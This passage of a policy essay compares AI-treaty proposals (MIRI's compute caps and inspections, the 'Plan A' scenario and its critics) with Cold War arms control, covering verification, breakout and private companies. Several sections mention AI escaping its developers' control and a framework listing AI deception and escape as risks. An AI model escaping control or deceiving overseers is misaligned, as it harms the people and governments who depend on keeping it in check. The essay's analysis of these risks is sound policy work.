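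Copied weights are even harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using powerful models that companies have already released openly. Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than the company needed to train it.

### A treaty that counts computing

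Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run it jointly through an executive council, with a technical staff under them.

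The main unit is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, a reasonable answer to R Street's objection that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The principal rules are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ must submit its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must each approve the run in writing.
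- Within 120 days, governments must move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the chips were doing. If the staff could not verify a cluster's work, its owner would have to switch it off.
- Governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview people who used to do such work, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers.

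The thresholds fit together because an unmonitored cluster could barely reach the banned amount of computation. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research, because otherwise the computation needed for the same result would fall three-fold each year and make that calculation obsolete. The research rules are the hardest part of the draft to verify, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working with ordinary computers on a different approach to AI could escape notice.

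Dodge and Hochberg's main objection is that American companies would obey a treaty while Chinese companies would not. The draft treaty largely addresses this at declared sites, because an American inspector could refuse a Chinese training run there regardless of what a Chinese court or Party committee thought. The objection remains unaddressed for any sites Beijing failed to declare.

For those, a government could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and each country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council, which includes China and the United States, must approve every one by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet veto in the Security Council protected Moscow from complaints under the BWC. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as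 their model, handles this better because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

A suspected government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand tighter monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. If those measures failed, or in an emergency, any member could act alone on credible evidence. The draft calls this a "Protective Action", which could mean sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing the chips or bombing the data center. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

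This is much harsher than anything in the Soviet-American treaties, and it probably wouldn't work against either of the two countries that matter most. The precedents in the draft include American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and on Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq could strike back with nuclear weapons. Iraq had also already suspended the programs that the strikes were supposed to damage, and that kind of intelligence failure would be the most dangerous between Washington and Beijing.

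The draft's second weakness is that the same clusters that make verification feasible could let a government expel the inspectors and break out within weeks or months. If 16 chips need two years for 10²⁴ operations, 100,000 chips at the same efficiency need less than three hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days. Failures and preparation would add time in a real project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but it would also deprive the world of today's AI, so they chose to keep the chips under guard.

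### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to deter breakout by making it ruinous. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. AI keeps improving under supervision, and according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy still grows extremely fast.

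Plan A also counts chips, but it regulates what companies do with them less rigidly than MIRI would. Governments locate nearly all computing and read the traffic between machines through taps on the optical cables. Companies publish their research, so rival firms and nonprofits around the world can spot a dangerous method as well as inspectors can. Under what the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction, each country keeps its newest computers where the other could reach them. If one government broke the deal, the other could destroy its chips but would lose its own.

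The ABM Treaty likewise kept both countries vulnerable. A threat against computers is more credible than a nuclear threat because it can be carried out without killing anyone. For the same reason, a government might carry it out too readily.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay posted on LessWrong, makes that objection and several others. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents shout and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critic objects that Plan A describes in detail how the countries could ruin each other but gives no procedure for settling such a dispute before it reaches that point. The critic also expects governments to hesitate before signing.

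The Soviet record makes this look less unusual than the critic suggests. The commission that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty could not rule on anything either, and the treaty lasted thirty years. But the superpowers had time to argue about one radar for six years. In the scenario, both sides would have less time, because companies everywhere would have just read about the method in dispute.

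The critic's point about warning signs is stronger. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on radars that show when missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other has them. Nothing comparable would show that a rival's AI was about to become uncontrollable, so leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree. The critic adds that China might come to rely less on AI chips than the United States does, in which case it could benefit from destroying everyone's chips.

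The plan's creators replied under the essay that they had debated how much structure to impose. They said that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation and that they would welcome a better design. They accepted that China would have less reason to want the deal if it caught up or didn't see the danger in a gap of a few months, but added that the United States might then want it more.

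The critic's last complaint is about privacy. If most work runs through AI, a government that can read all AI traffic can read nearly everything. Plan A guarantees that companies keep no record of what people ask, but only for up to 100,000 H100s' worth of computing. The limit for computing without that protection is 100 billion, so at those limits the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. The creators answered that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. That would help Americans who trusted their government to keep the promise, but it would do little for anyone in China, where the state already reads private messages and the treaty would require it to build the equipment.

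### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint staff check records of chip use, with no cap on what either could build. The purpose is to give warning, which both might want if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to produce a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give warning. Daley places large clusters between missiles and biotechnology because they are physical plants with visible power supplies, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies.

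His first warning is that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. A monitor checking the size of a training run may want to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information shows how quickly the country could expand its computing and where the bottlenecks are.

His second point is that better analysis helps spies as much as inspectors. Reports on chip use that are harmless individually might together show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and publications, they could reveal when the next model is due. The inspected country also has to worry about what an adversary's future AI could extract from data handed over now.

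The third warning, which Daley illustrates with the test-ban dispute, is that politicians decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. Opponents of a deal can always describe one more way to cheat. If a regime can detect training runs above a certain size, opponents will ask about runs split among several companies, or about models that improve by using more computation for each answer rather than by further training.

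Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. Governments restrict the data because they fear spying, the missing data leaves doubts, and opponents use those doubts to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. A more capable monitor can therefore make agreement less likely. This seems to describe the risk correctly, but the cycle is not inevitable, since the scanner at Votkinsk interrupted it for missiles.

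An equivalent for chips would confirm the size of a training run and reveal nothing else. Daley calls this property filterability, and wants the inspected country to be able to verify what the monitors collected and kept. Cryptographers can do something like it for narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it would survive an attack by a hostile government. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes such a system so that readers can look for flaws in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report reliably on their own activity even if a competent government wanted to falsify the reports.

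Governments could start this work without trusting each other or agreeing on a limit. Seismologists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley recommends something similar for AI, in much shorter cycles. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Either country could learn from such tests even if the other did not intend to sign a treaty.

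### Companies, courts and speed

The Soviet government owned every factory and laboratory that its treaties covered, whereas private companies build most advanced AI in both the United States and China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A treats the American president as if he could order the companies to comply, rebuild their data centers and bind the country for a decade. But Congress controls laws and spending, and the companies could go to court over their property and constitutional rights.

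Inspection would still be possible. Private contractors also built American missiles, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one of their plants in Utah. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector. Admitting a Chinese inspector to an American AI company would be harder, because the company would have to trust a foreign rival with secrets worth billions of dollars.

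Friedman's criticism is also relevant to Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a treaty would bind only Americans. The institutions that would make American companies obey a treaty could first delay or block it. Beijing could make its companies comply sooner, but it could just as easily order one of them to cheat. Private ownership creates more witnesses, because chip suppliers, landlords, investors and former employees learn something about a large project. American intelligence could use such people as sources in China too, though these sources would take much greater risks.

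The pace of AI makes each of these difficulties worse. A lawsuit can last longer than a generation of models. Daley warns that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, they have "information, not a warning". The United States could watch from space as Moscow dismantled a radar at its demand, but if it demanded that Beijing delete a model, it would have no way to know whether a copy remained.

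### The danger to the cheater

A hidden AI might endanger its owner if it became capable enough to escape its developers' control, whereas a hidden missile poses little danger to its owner as long as nobody finds it. Scher and colleagues therefore call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and describe the incentive to cheat as an illusion. If they are right, AI differs from both missiles and biological weapons in a way that favors cooperation, because a government would have reason to keep an agreement even if nobody could verify its compliance.

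The deterrent works only on a government that believes in the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 from a secret project if it kept control of the result and lose 1,000 if it didn't. A leader who put the chance of losing control at 20 percent would expect a loss of 120, while one who put it at 1 percent would expect a gain of 89. The break-even point is about 9 percent, so the two leaders would make opposite decisions. Nobody can measure the real probability, and the people best placed to estimate it would often be the engineers who wanted to build the system.

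Germ weapons also endangered the country that made them, yet Moscow kept its program going for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak. The officials in charge did not live next to Compound 19, where the leak occurred, and a leak could not destroy the state. An AI that escaped control might threaten the officials in charge of it too, which would be a stronger deterrent, but no government has experienced that danger.

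Fear of a catastrophe can even encourage cheating. If Chinese leaders thought the Americans were secretly building a dangerous system, they would no longer expect their own restraint to protect them. They might prefer to build one first and trust their own engineers to control it. American leaders could reason the same way. A secret project would probably also be less safe, since few outside experts could examine it.

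Beijing's beliefs about losing control of AI therefore matter more for an AI agreement than any Soviet leader's view of missiles did for the INF Treaty. The Chinese framework that lists deception and escape among AI's risks is mildly encouraging. But fear of losing control would do little to deter a government that accepted limits mainly to slow the Americans down, as Dodge and Hochberg expect, and that is the government Washington would most need to deter.

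People inside a secret project may believe the danger is real even if their leaders do not. Scher and colleagues propose that governments offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation, and to their family. Pasechnik, the best Western source on Biopreparat, was such an insider, but he defected more than 17 years after Moscow signed the ban on biological weapons. A witness to a forbidden training run might have only weeks to come forward.
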